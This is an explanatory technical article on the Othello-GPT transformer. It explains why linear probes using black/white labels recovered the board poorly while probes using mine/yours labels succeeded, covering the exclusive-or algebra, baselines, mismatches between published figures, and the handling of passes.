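# Board state in a transformer trained on Othello: why linear probes first failed and then succeeded

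## Othello, the trained transformer and what a probe measures

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Researchers trained it in 2022 to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. They labelled every disc on the board black or white and trained a linear classifier to recover those labels from the model's internal activations, but the classifier did badly. A year later, researchers instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear classifier using the same activations got more than 99% of the squares right.

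Researchers call such classifiers probes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the model and reported the first result in *Emergent World Representations*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported the second in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Nanda had already found the effect in a weekend's work, which he describes in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Wattenberg is an author of both papers. The second team used the weights that the first had published, so the network stayed the same and only the experimenters' description of the board changed. That makes the case a good test of how much anyone can conclude about a network from a failed probe.

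### The game

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player places a disc so that a row of one or more opposing discs has a disc of the player's own colour at each end, then flips the opposing discs in that row. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and one move can flip discs along several lines. A move that flips nothing is illegal. A player who has no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

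A filled square in Othello stays filled, but its disc can change colour. Li and colleagues list C5, D6, E3 and F4 as the possible opening moves, which means that black starts with discs on D4 and E5 and white with discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can then play C6, which lies on a diagonal with D5 and white's disc on E4, so D5 turns white again. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player has placed a disc there. Chess pieces do not change colour, and Nanda judges an Othello board much harder than a chess board to work out from a list of moves.

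### The model

Li and colleagues were inspired by a 2021 experiment in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts. The model's predictions suggested that it tracked the board, but nobody had studied how. Othello has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a model to memorize.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, with eight attention heads in each, and a width of 512. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc (Nanda counts 61, including one for a pass). The model receives each game as a list of squares, with no board, no rules and no record of which colour made which move. The vectors that represent the squares start out random, so the model must learn even that C4 is next to B4 from training.

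Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves and kept another 3.8 million for validation. The model had to predict the next move at every point in a game. Because the moves were random, the best prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal ones. The model came close to this in the games that Nanda examined, giving each legal move a log probability of around −2, or about 13%, and illegal moves around −11, or roughly one in 60,000.

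Internally, the model holds 512 numbers for each move in the list. They start as the vector for the square just played, together with information about its place in the list, and each layer adds to them in two steps, which Nanda and colleagues write out as equations. Let x⁰ be the starting vector and xˡ the numbers after layer l. Then

xᵐⁱᵈ = xˡ⁻¹ + (the sum of the outputs of the eight attention heads)

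xˡ = xᵐⁱᵈ + MLP(xᵐⁱᵈ)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier moves. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that then processes the information gathered at the current move. Later moves have no influence, so the numbers for move 20 depend only on moves 1 to 20. After layer 8, a final linear map turns the 512 numbers into a score for each possible next move. The running total is called the residual stream, and "activations" below means these 512 numbers after a given layer.

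It isn't obvious that a transformer trained on Othello would compute the board. A programmer would start from the four central discs and update the position one move at a time. The transformer can't loop like that, because it processes all the moves in parallel and has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves.

The trained model almost always picks a legal move. At each step of the validation games, Li and colleagues checked whether the move to which the model gave the highest probability was legal. This top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. They also trained a separate model on championship games between human experts, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. The higher error could come from the smaller dataset, which had about 112,000 games, or from the different style of play, since experts choose moves to win.

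To test whether memorization could explain the 0.01% error rate, Li and colleagues trained a model on another 20 million generated games, none of which opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. The model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. The missing games resembled the training games in some ways, since the four openings are equivalent by symmetry and different lists of moves can lead to the same position. But the model receives only lists of moves, not positions, and none of the lists it trained on began with C5, so pure memorization can't explain the low error rate.

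A model that predicts legal moves doesn't necessarily work out the state of the board. It might predict many of them using rules of thumb about which squares tend to be playable, and when. Its legal moves alone can't show which method it uses, so Li and colleagues examined its activations.

### Probes

To train a probe, the experimenter runs the trained model on many games and saves the activations after some layer, along with the true board state, which an ordinary program can compute from the moves. The probe, a much smaller classifier, then learns to predict the state of each square from the 512 activations. The model's weights do not change while the probe is trained.

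A linear probe has no hidden layer. Li and colleagues write it as

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the list of activations and W holds 512 × 3 weights for each square. For each of the three possible states of the square, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products. The softmax turns the three sums into probabilities without changing their order, so the largest sum wins. A set of probes for the whole board has 64 × 3 × 512 weights, or 98,304.

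Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the geometry of a linear probe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. If the activations are the coordinates of a point, the probe divides the space with a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and assigns one label to the points on one side and another label to the rest. The probe's weights give the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. The probe can therefore tell whether square D5, for example, is filled or empty only if the points for the two cases already lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane.

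A nonlinear probe, in the form Li and colleagues used, puts one hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each of the three scores is then a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. The dividing surfaces can now bend, and adding hidden units lets them take more intricate shapes.

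Researchers judge a probe by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples not used to train it. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their pairs of activations and board states to training and the rest to validation, so positions from the same game could appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues split their data by game, with 3.5 million games for training and 1,000 for testing. This split is stricter, though a linear probe has too few weights to memorize much about individual games.

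A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline, a score that can be reached without anything the model learned. In the data, 52.95% of squares are empty, so a probe that always guesses "empty" is right that often. Nanda and colleagues also tried guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. Training the same probe on a network with random weights gives a more telling baseline. Such a network scrambles the moves without destroying them, and part of the board is easy to recover from the moves. A square outside the centre is filled if somebody has played there, which Li and colleagues point out is a linear function of the input. A disc's colour is harder to recover because it depends on every flip since the disc was placed.

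A probe gives a null result when it does little or no better than its baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a score can be good compared with a constant guess but weak compared with a probe on a random network.

Nonlinear probes can find everything that linear probes find, and more, but a strong probe may compute the answer itself. In Nanda's extreme example, a powerful model used as the probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. Its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the transformer's. Comparison with the random network offers some protection, because a probe that computed the board by itself should do about as well there. A linear probe is safer because a single set of weighted sums can't replay a game of Othello.

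Linear readings also match how the transformer works. Attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream (after a rescaling step), so the next layer can easily extract what a linear probe can. Nanda and colleagues note that because the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, a linear reading splits into a contribution from each component, and a researcher can trace where the information came from.

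Much of this preference rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store the features they compute as directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations is enough to read them. Nanda and colleagues called the hypothesis controversial in 2023, while Beckmann and Queloz cite empirical and theoretical arguments for it.

### Two ways to label a disc

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. These labels are absolute, meaning they don't depend on whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues instead used the relative labels mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move and "yours" means a disc of the opponent.

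The two opening moves from earlier, black on C5 and white on C6, show how the labels behave:

| Square | Absolute, after C5 | Relative, after C5 (white to move) | Absolute, after C6 | Relative, after C6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D5 | black | yours | white | yours |
| E5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E4 | white | mine | white | yours |
| C6 | empty | empty | white | yours |

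The disc on E5 keeps its colour throughout but its relative label changes, while the disc on D5 flips and its label stays "yours". Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either set of labels into the other without losing information. An experimenter who picks one set is choosing a label basis, which is one of the alternative sets of categories that describe the same state equally fully.

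The sources number layers differently. Li and colleagues count them from 1 to 8, but Nanda counts them from 0 in his post, so his "layer 6" is the seventh layer. Nanda and colleagues use x⁰ for the vector that enters the first layer, though one row of their accuracy table appears to start a layer later. Below, layers run from 1 to 8, and "after layer 6" means after the sixth layer has added its output.

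Move numbering needs more care, because it determines which color "mine" refers to. Nanda describes odd moves as the ones with black to play, which is correct if counting starts at 0. The numbering below starts at 1. Black makes move 1, and the activations after it correspond to a position with white to play, so "mine" means white after odd-numbered moves and black after even-numbered ones. A pass can break this alternation, but Nanda found passes rare enough to basically ignore.

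## What the probes found under each set of labels

### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe after each of the eight layers, always with absolute labels. They did this for an untrained network with random weights, for the model trained on championship games and for the model trained on random legal games. Their results are error rates, meaning the percentage of squares that a probe got wrong:

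| After layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
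| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did badly. On the model trained on random games, their lowest error was 20.4%, or about 13 of the 64 squares, after layer 3. At the same layer of the untrained network, the error was 27.6%, or about 18 squares. Li and colleagues called the improvement marginal. The linear error rose after layer 3 and reached 23.1% after layer 8.

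The nonlinear probes did far better, with error on the same model falling to 1.7% after layer 7, or about one wrong square per board. On the untrained network, the probe's hidden layer lowered the error by at most 2.5 points, which counts against the worry that the nonlinear probe worked out the board by itself. Chance doesn't explain the differences either, because Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 points.

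The championship model shows the same contrast in a weaker form. The linear probes' error stayed close to 24% at every layer, while the nonlinear probes' error fell to 9.4% after layer 4, or about six wrong squares per board. Nanda takes this to mean that the model represents the board much less accurately, which fits the fact that it predicted illegal moves more often.

Li and colleagues also found that the nonlinear probe became more accurate as they added hidden units. When they grouped squares by how long each had been in its current state, probes with a moderate number of hidden units were most accurate on squares that had gone unchanged for some time, but not for too long. They concluded that the model's record of a square takes a while to settle after a change and later fades.

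Extra hidden units could have helped for two reasons. The model might store the board in a form that only a curved surface can separate. Or it might store simpler pieces of information in linear form, which the probe's hidden units then combine into the colour of each disc. A good nonlinear probe would succeed in both cases, so the error rates can't show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues favoured the first, writing that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

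### How bad is an error of 20%?

Much of the nearly 80% accuracy is easy to get, even with three possible answers. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends reading a probe's score between a floor, the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. The ceiling here is 100% because the list of moves completely determines an Othello board.

Counting discs gives a rough floor for accuracy. After move t the board holds t + 4 discs, so over moves 1 to 59 it holds 34 on average, which fills 53% of the squares. Someone who knew which squares were filled but guessed each disc's colour at random would get half of the filled squares wrong, for an error of 26.6% and an accuracy of 73.4%.

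(The same count suggests a slip in the 2022 paper. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%, which would make 53% of the squares empty. If every move counts equally, it's the other way round: about 47% are empty, and the constant guess is wrong about 53% of the time. None of the probe results depend on this.)

The linear probes on the untrained network scored about as well as the coin toss, or slightly worse. On the trained model, the best linear probe covered about 23% of the distance from the coin-toss score to the ceiling, against 94% for the best nonlinear probe. Measuring from the coin-toss score flatters the probes, because some colours are easier to predict than a coin toss assumes. For instance, a disc in a corner can never flip, so it keeps the colour of the player who placed it. The linear probes therefore recovered which squares were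 filled but little about the colours.

### Separate probes for black and white to move

In March 2023 Nanda kept the linear probes and the colour labels (black, white or empty), but trained one probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both probes came close to perfect accuracy.

So the colours were linearly decodable, as long as each probe covered only black's turns or only white's. Within either set of turns, absolute and relative labels differ only in name (with black to move, every black disc is "mine"), so a probe that predicts one set of labels also predicts the other.

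Nanda compared the black-to-move and white-to-move probes by subtracting, for each square, each probe's weights for white from its weights for black. The result is a direction in activation space. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the probe predicts black over white. For each square, the two probes' directions were nearly opposite.

Suppose the activations give square D5 a score of +3 along the black-to-move probe's direction. That score means the disc on D5 is black when black is about to move, but white when white is about to move, because the white-to-move probe's direction points the opposite way. In both cases the disc belongs to the player about to move. A single linear probe for both turns would need weights that point both ways at once, which is roughly why it fails with absolute labels.

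If the two probes are near negatives of each other, each should work on the other's positions once its answers for black and white are swapped. Nanda tested this without further training. The black-to-move probe did fairly well on positions with white to move, though it was less accurate in the corners. He had trained it on activations from after layer 7, and it also worked well on those from after layer 5, but less well after layers 4 and 8.

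Several features of this test made it easier than the one in 2022:

- Splitting the games by turn told each probe which colour was about to move, so it didn't have to recover that from the activations.
- Nanda probed one late layer for his main result, while Li and colleagues reported all eight.
- He left out the first five and last five moves of every game, in training and in scoring, because the model "seemed to do weirder things" there. After the first move, for example, the activations were about 20 times as large as after any other.
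- He scored the probes on 100 games, or about 5,000 positions.

Nanda called his task "somewhat easier" because he believed that Li and colleagues had used whole games. Leaving out the last moves probably helped, since Nanda and colleagues later found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of a game. His near-perfect scores therefore aren't directly comparable with the 20.4% error from 2022. The relation between the two sets of weights is stronger evidence, because easier positions would raise the accuracy of both probes without making one probe's weights the negative of the other's.

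### One probe with relative labels

Nanda remarked in his post that it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all moves and flip the labels according to the turn. He and his colleagues did so in a September 2023 paper, which they presented that December at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. They trained one linear probe per layer on positions from both turns. The probes converged after about 100,000 samples, out of 3.5 million available games. They stopped training when results on 512 validation games no longer improved.

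The best of these probes got 99.6% of the squares right. For comparison, the paper also gives results for linear and nonlinear probes with absolute labels. The table sets the best accuracy in each case beside the best from 2022, with the 2022 error rates turned into accuracies:

| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy, 2022 | Best accuracy, 2023 | Wrong squares per board, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 16 |
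| Absolute | Nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| Relative | Linear | not reported | 99.6% | 0.3 |

With absolute labels, the linear probe scored barely above the coin-toss baseline of 73.4%. The same kind of probe scored about 99.5% when trained on relative labels. This was slightly better than the nonlinear probe's score with absolute labels, although the linear probe had no hidden layer.

The linear probe with absolute labels stayed between 74.4% and 75.0% accuracy from layer 1 to layer 7, while the nonlinear probe rose from 88.6% at layer 1 to 98.7% at layer 6. The linear probe with relative labels also improved with depth, from 90.9% to a peak of 99.6%. So the activations held more information about the board in later layers, but the linear probe with absolute labels did not detect the increase.

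Other researchers have since obtained almost the same accuracies. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model, and their best linear probes scored 75.8% with absolute labels and 99.5% with relative ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% on 10,000 test games for a linear probe trained on only 50,000 games.

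The 2025 paper also tests whether the model keeps a second linear copy of the board. A linear probe has three sets of weights for each square, but its prediction depends only on the differences between the three scores, so it uses only two directions per square. The researchers removed those directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell to 33%, which they treat as random guessing, and they conclude that there is no second copy. The drop is large, but always answering "empty" would score higher than 33% over whole games, so the result may also depend on how they trained or scored the new probe.

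### Where the figures do not match

Nanda and colleagues used the network that Li and colleagues had published, but the accuracies they reported in 2023 for linear probes with absolute labels are 3.3 to 4.6 points below Li and colleagues' 2022 figures from layer 1 to layer 7. Hazineh and colleagues' figures, from 74.9% to 75.8%, are much closer to the 2023 figures, so the 2022 figures are the unusual ones. The looser split of the data in 2022 may have raised accuracy a little, but it may not explain the whole gap, because a linear probe can memorize very little about individual games. The 2022 and 2023 accuracies for nonlinear probes are much closer, within about one point at every layer that both papers cover.

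The untrained baselines are much further apart. Linear probes on a random network scored between 71.1% and 73.3% in 2022, but only between 33.9% and 37% in 2023. The 2023 figures are close to the one in three expected from random guessing among three labels. They are also far below the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. That guess needs no network, so a well-fitted probe on a random network should at least come near it. The 2023 baseline is therefore a poor measure of what training added. The 2022 baseline is safer, and 99.6% is still a large gain over its top figure of 73.3%.

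The third mismatch is within the 2023 table, whose columns run from x⁰ to x⁷. The row for relative labels starts at 90.9%, but x⁰ is the vector that enters the first layer and contains no information about earlier moves. A probe at that stage can do little more than guess a typical board for that point in the game. With absolute labels, the linear probe scored 62.2% there, almost the same as the 61.8% from guessing the most common states.

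Relative labels can't explain a score as high as 90.9%, because the probe would still need to recover which squares were filled. Correctly labeling a square as mine, yours or empty also settles whether it is filled, so the probe would be right at least 90.9% of the time on that easier question. Nanda and colleagues measured this separately, and their probe told filled squares from empty ones with 76.8% accuracy at x⁰ and 98.9% once the first layer's attention heads had brought in the earlier moves.

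The most likely explanation is that the row for relative labels starts after layer 1, so its eight figures belong to layers 1 to 8. The paper's notation is inconsistent in a way that allows this shift. By its equations, the eighth layer produces x⁸, but according to the text, the final prediction comes from x⁷, which would be right if x⁰ meant the activations after the first layer. The rows for absolute labels seem correctly placed, since the nonlinear accuracy under x¹ is 88.6%, and Li and colleagues' figure after layer 1 works out to 88.7%.

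Hazineh and colleagues number their layers from 1 to 8, so their results provide an outside check on the disputed row. Their accuracies with relative labels were 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%. The disputed row has 90.9, 94.8, 97.2, 98.3, 99.0, 99.4, 99.6 and 99.5%, and no pair differs by more than 0.1 points. They trained a separate model, so the match can't prove that the row is shifted, but it would be a strange coincidence if the row weren't.

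If the row is shifted, the peak of 99.6% comes after layer 7 instead of layer 6, and the model represents slightly less of the board at each stage than the printed columns indicate. The difference is largest after layer 1, where the accuracy would be 90.9% instead of 94.8%. The comparison between labels barely changes. After layer 6, the accuracies would be 99.4% for the linear probe with relative labels, 98.7% for the nonlinear probe with absolute labels, and 74.8% for the linear probe with absolute labels.

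## Why black and white labels defeat a linear probe

The two sets of labels describe the same boards, so the gap between 75% and 99.6% accuracy must come from what a linear probe can read from the activations. A disc's relative label can change even when neither player flips it. For example, black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Suppose black opens with E3, which turns E4 black, and white answers with F5, which turns E5 white. D4 stays black after both moves, but its relative label changes from "yours" after black's move, when it is white's turn, to "mine" after white's reply, when it is black's turn.

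If the activations represent the owner of D4 in relative form, the number for the owner changes sign between these two moves, but a probe with absolute labels must output "black" both times.

### Colour as a product of two signs

Let p be the turn, +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For a filled square, let r be the relative colour, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let c be the absolute colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

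c = p × r

After E3, D4 has p = −1 and r = −1, and the product is +1, or black. After F5, both signs are +1 and the product is +1 again. There are four possible cases:

| About to move | Relative label | p | r | c = p × r | Absolute label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

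This pattern is an exclusive-or. A disc is white if either white is about to move or the disc belongs to the opponent, but not both. If both or neither are true, the disc is black.

A linear probe prefers black to white when the difference between their two scores is positive. With p and r as inputs, that difference is a weighted sum of the form

s = ap + br + d

where a and b are weights and d is a constant. (The published formulas for the probes have no constant, but any part of the activations that stays roughly the same from move to move can serve as one.) To get all four cases right, s must be positive in the first and last rows of the table and negative in the middle two:

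a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0

Adding the first pair gives 2d > 0, and adding the second pair gives 2d < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right. The score s = p + r − 1 is positive only when black is about to move and the disc is "mine", so it gets the first three rows right and misses the last. If the four cases were equally common, these hand-set weights could get 75% of the colours right.

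Training doesn't find those weights because it minimizes a loss that depends on how confident each answer is, as well as whether it is correct, and a confident mistake adds a lot to that loss. Multiplying the score in each row by the correct sign c gives a number that is positive when the answer is correct, and larger when the probe is more confident in that correct answer. For any a, b and d, these four numbers add up to zero, so a gain in some rows is always offset by an equal loss in others.

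The usual loss for a two-way choice is log(1 + e^(−cs)), which rises more for a wrong answer than it falls for a right answer with an equally large score. When the values of cs must average zero, the loss is lowest if every row scores zero. The probe then predicts a 50% chance of black every time, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69 per disc. The rule with three right answers has an average loss of about 1.00, because its one wrong answer has such a large score. Least squares gives the same result. With balanced cases, the average squared error is 1 + a² + b² + d², which is smallest when a, b and d are all zero. Both methods give turn and relative colour no weight, although the two together determine whether the disc is black or white.

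The same algebra explains why separate probes for each player's turn worked. When black is to move, p is +1 and c equals r, and when white is to move, p is −1 and c equals −r. Each case is linear on its own, but a single probe has to fit both, which makes the combined task what Nanda calls "a pathological example for linear probes".

This argument assumes that the activations contain nothing closer to the absolute colour than p and r. A network could also multiply the two signs itself and store the product along a separate direction, which a linear probe with absolute labels would then have found. The poor results from 2022 were therefore good evidence that Othello-GPT has no such direction for black against white, but much weaker evidence about whether it stores the board linearly at all.

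### What the hidden layer can do

A nonlinear probe can form the product with very little machinery. The sum p + r is 2 or −2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so

c = |p + r| − 1

Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |p + r| = ReLU(p + r) + ReLU(−p − r). One unit isn't enough because its output never decreases as its weighted sum increases. A threshold on the output is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the sum, which a linear probe can already apply.

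The formula that Li and colleagues give for their nonlinear probe has no constants, but the probe can still identify the colour with four hidden units. It can score black as |p + r| and white as |p − r|. The correct colour then always scores 2 and the other scores 0.

Nanda was the first to suggest in print that the nonlinear probe did something like this. He speculated that it extracted two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and took their exclusive-or. He also reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in a discussion with Wattenberg, had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Wattenberg had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

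The algebra shows that a small hidden layer could combine the two features, but not that the trained probes did. Analyzing a trained probe would settle this. Nanda's main idea at the start of his project was to figure out how one of the published nonlinear probes worked, but he thought it would be a pain and looked at the model's neurons instead. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis since.

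Indirect evidence suggests that the activations contain both features this account needs, the relative colours and whose turn it is. A linear probe reads the relative colours almost perfectly. The turn is very probably there too. The model adds a learned vector for each place in the list of moves to the vector for the square just played. With about 60 vectors of each kind in a space of 512 dimensions, there is ample room for a direction that separates odd places from even ones whatever the square. Nanda proposes finding this direction by subtracting the average vector for odd places from the average for even places, though he left this as an exercise for others.

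If the nonlinear probe reads relative colours and multiplies them by the turn, its accuracy should rise as those colours become easier to read, and it should rarely beat a linear probe that reads them directly. The 2023 results of Nanda and colleagues fit this. When the row for relative labels is moved one layer later, as the evidence suggests it should be, the nonlinear probe with absolute labels is less accurate than the linear probe with relative labels at every layer from 1 to 7, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. This isn't proof, because almost any method of recovering the board would do better in layers where the model represents it better.

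In 2022, Li and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added hidden units. This fits the account less well, because the construction needs only a handful per square. Perhaps the extra units did something else. But spare units could help even if the account is right, because training a tiny network on exclusive-or can get stuck in a poor solution and the real activations hold p and r with some noise.

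A sharper test would remove the direction that encodes whose turn it is from the activations and then retrain both probes. If the exclusive-or account is right, the nonlinear probe with absolute labels should lose most of its ability to tell black from white, while the linear probe with relative labels should barely change. The test would have to remove all information about the turn, because a retrained probe would use whatever was left.

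### What the failing probe still gets right

A linear probe can't combine turn and relative colour, but it still gets 75% of the squares right, mostly because it can tell empty squares from filled ones. An empty square is empty whoever is about to move, so the sign p doesn't affect its label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found this separation in the geometry of the model. Their probe learns one vector for each square, one for each label, and a map that links the two. Among the label vectors, the main axis of variation separates empty from filled, and the second, the only one with the sign problem, separates the current player from the opponent.

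By the earlier disc count, a probe that identified empty squares perfectly and guessed each disc's colour at random would score 73.4%. The three measured scores for trained models range from 75.0% to 79.6%, only about 1.5 to 6 points higher. (Judging by the same count, the 52.95% that Li and colleagues' main text gives for always answering "empty" appears to be an error rate, not an accuracy.)

None of the papers that report these scores explains the difference, but part of it follows from the rules. The four cases in the table aren't equally common, because the player who has just moved tends to be ahead. A move adds one disc and flips at least one, so it raises the mover's lead by at least three. For example, black leads four discs to one after E3, and the players are level at three each after F5. If neither player passes, the mover's leads after two consecutive moves add up to one plus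 twice the number of discs the second move flips. That sum is at least three, so the mover's average lead is at least 1.5 discs.

A linear probe can improve its score with a rule based only on whose turn it is, labeling every disc black when white is to move and white when black is to move. If each move flipped only one disc, this rule would raise the score from 73.4% to 74.6%. With an average of two flips per move, the score would reach 75.4%, which is close to two of the three measured results.

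The player who placed a disc is another clue to its current colour. In a game without passes, black makes the odd-numbered moves, so the list of moves gives each disc's original colour without working out flips. Using absolute labels, Garg predicted 76.8% of the squares correctly from disc placement without flips, and 74.5% from the model's activations. Adding the activations to the placement information did not improve the predictions.

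The table compares these scores. The share of colours right is an estimate for the measured probes and for Garg's placement score. It assumes no mistakes about which squares are empty and an average of 34 discs on the board.

| Source of the prediction | Colours right | Squares right |
|---|---|---|
| Emptiness and a coin toss | 50% | 73.4% |
| Emptiness and turn, one flip per move | 52% | 74.6% |
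| Emptiness and turn, two flips per move | 54% | 75.4% |
| Disc placement without flips (Garg) | 56% | 76.8% |
| Emptiness and the best hand-set rule for p and r | 75% | 86.7% |
| Linear probe, absolute labels (Nanda and colleagues) | 53% | 75.0% |
| Linear probe, absolute labels (Hazineh and colleagues) | 54% | 75.8% |
| Linear probe, absolute labels (Li and colleagues) | 62% | 79.6% |

Emptiness and a weak clue from the turn are enough to explain the two results from 2023, but not Li and colleagues' result. Particular squares, such as corners, whose discs never flip, could explain some of the difference. All three results fall well short of 86.7%, the score from reading emptiness perfectly and setting the weights on p and r by hand to get three cases in four right. The algebra predicts this shortfall for a trained probe, because training does not favor those weights.

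### Why "mine" and "yours" suit the task

The algebra doesn't explain why the model stores relative colours, but the likely reason is a symmetry in the rules. If every disc changes colour and the move passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Nanda notes this symmetry and points out that the model plays both colours.

In the notation above, swapping the colours changes the sign of p and of every c. The relative colours don't change, since (−p) × (−c) = p × c. It follows that the legal moves depend only on the relative colours and the empty squares. If white is about to move, swapping the colours gives a position where black is about to move, with the same relative colours and the same legal moves. One rule for black, written in terms of "mine" and "yours", therefore covers both players.

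The opening from the start of this section shows how relative labels reduce the number of detectors a network needs. White's F5 was legal because F5 was empty, E5 held a black disc and D5 a white one. Black can now reply with D6, because D6 is empty, D5 holds a white disc and D4 a black one. In absolute labels these are two different patterns, and each makes a move legal only on one player's turn. In relative labels both lines are empty, yours, mine. A network that detects this pattern needs one detector for each line on the board instead of two, and it doesn't have to check the turn again. Both players' moves also help train the same detector.

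Shared patterns matter more than shared positions because short lines like these often appear in the training games with the colours either way round. In a game without passes, black always moves when the number of discs is even. Swapping the colours gives white the move but leaves that number unchanged, so a whole position and its colour-swapped version can't both occur in such games.

Othello-GPT can label each position from the point of view of whoever moves next because it has no running board to relabel. A program that updated one board after each move would have to relabel every disc on every turn. Othello-GPT still needs to track whose turn it is, if only because the four starting discs have fixed colours, so there is good reason to expect p among the activations.

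Nanda and colleagues admit that they saw only in hindsight that this encoding is "perfectly 'sensible'" for a model of such a symmetric game. Because of the symmetry, relative colours are enough to find the legal moves, and using them takes less of the network's capacity. But training need not produce them, because a network with enough capacity could learn separate rules for black and white. Probing was needed to establish which approach this network had learned.

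### When a player passes

The explanation so far assumes that the turn alternates with the move number, which stops being true when a player has to pass. Nanda and colleagues made the same assumption when they labelled black as "mine" at odd timesteps and white as "mine" at even ones, and Lee and colleagues still described the labels this way in 2026.

A post on the Ludii Forum, about a game-playing program that ended Othello games too early, describes a position in which black must pass. White has just taken the lower right corner, and black has no legal move. Under the official rules white should move again, into the upper left corner, after which black has exactly one move. White has then made two moves in a row, so the players swap odd- and even-numbered moves from then on.

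Li and colleagues' vocabulary of 60 squares has no word for a pass, so nothing in the move list marks one. (If the lists used the extra word that Nanda counts, a pass would take up a place and the players would still alternate between odd and even positions.) After a pass, labels based on odd and even moves have the wrong value of p and therefore the wrong sign of r. Empty squares are unaffected, but every disc gets the opposite relative label until another pass restores the order.

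Nanda avoided the problem by excluding games with passes from his data. If the 2023 test games included any, the overall accuracy limits how many positions they could have affected. Suppose the activations follow the real turn, and a pass comes late, with about 54 discs on the board. A probe that read the activations correctly would then disagree with the mistaken labels on every occupied square, about 84% of the board. With an average accuracy of 99.6%, at most about one position in 200 could be like this.

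Even so, passes might explain part of the drop in accuracy towards the end of games. Nanda and colleagues, who saw this drop, suggest that the model may not fully compute the board, either because simpler cues are enough to find the legal moves or because the computation is difficult. Wrong labels after a pass would produce a similar drop, because passes are more likely when few squares are left.

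Handling a pass is harder for the model than counting moves, because to predict the next move correctly it has to detect from the board that one player has no legal move and the other moves again. Games with a pass would show whether the activations follow the real turn or only the move number. If, after a pass, a probe trained on ordinary games gave the opposite answer from the odd-and-even labels on nearly every filled square, the activations would be following the real turn. An experimenter can get correct labels for these games from the program that replays them, which has to track who is moving in order to flip the right discs.

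## How neurons and attention heads led to the new labels

Nanda found the new labels by studying the model's neurons and attention heads rather than by trying more probes. He had never trained a probe before this project. His clue was a neuron that looked erratic when he described the board in black and white, but simple when he described it with the new labels.

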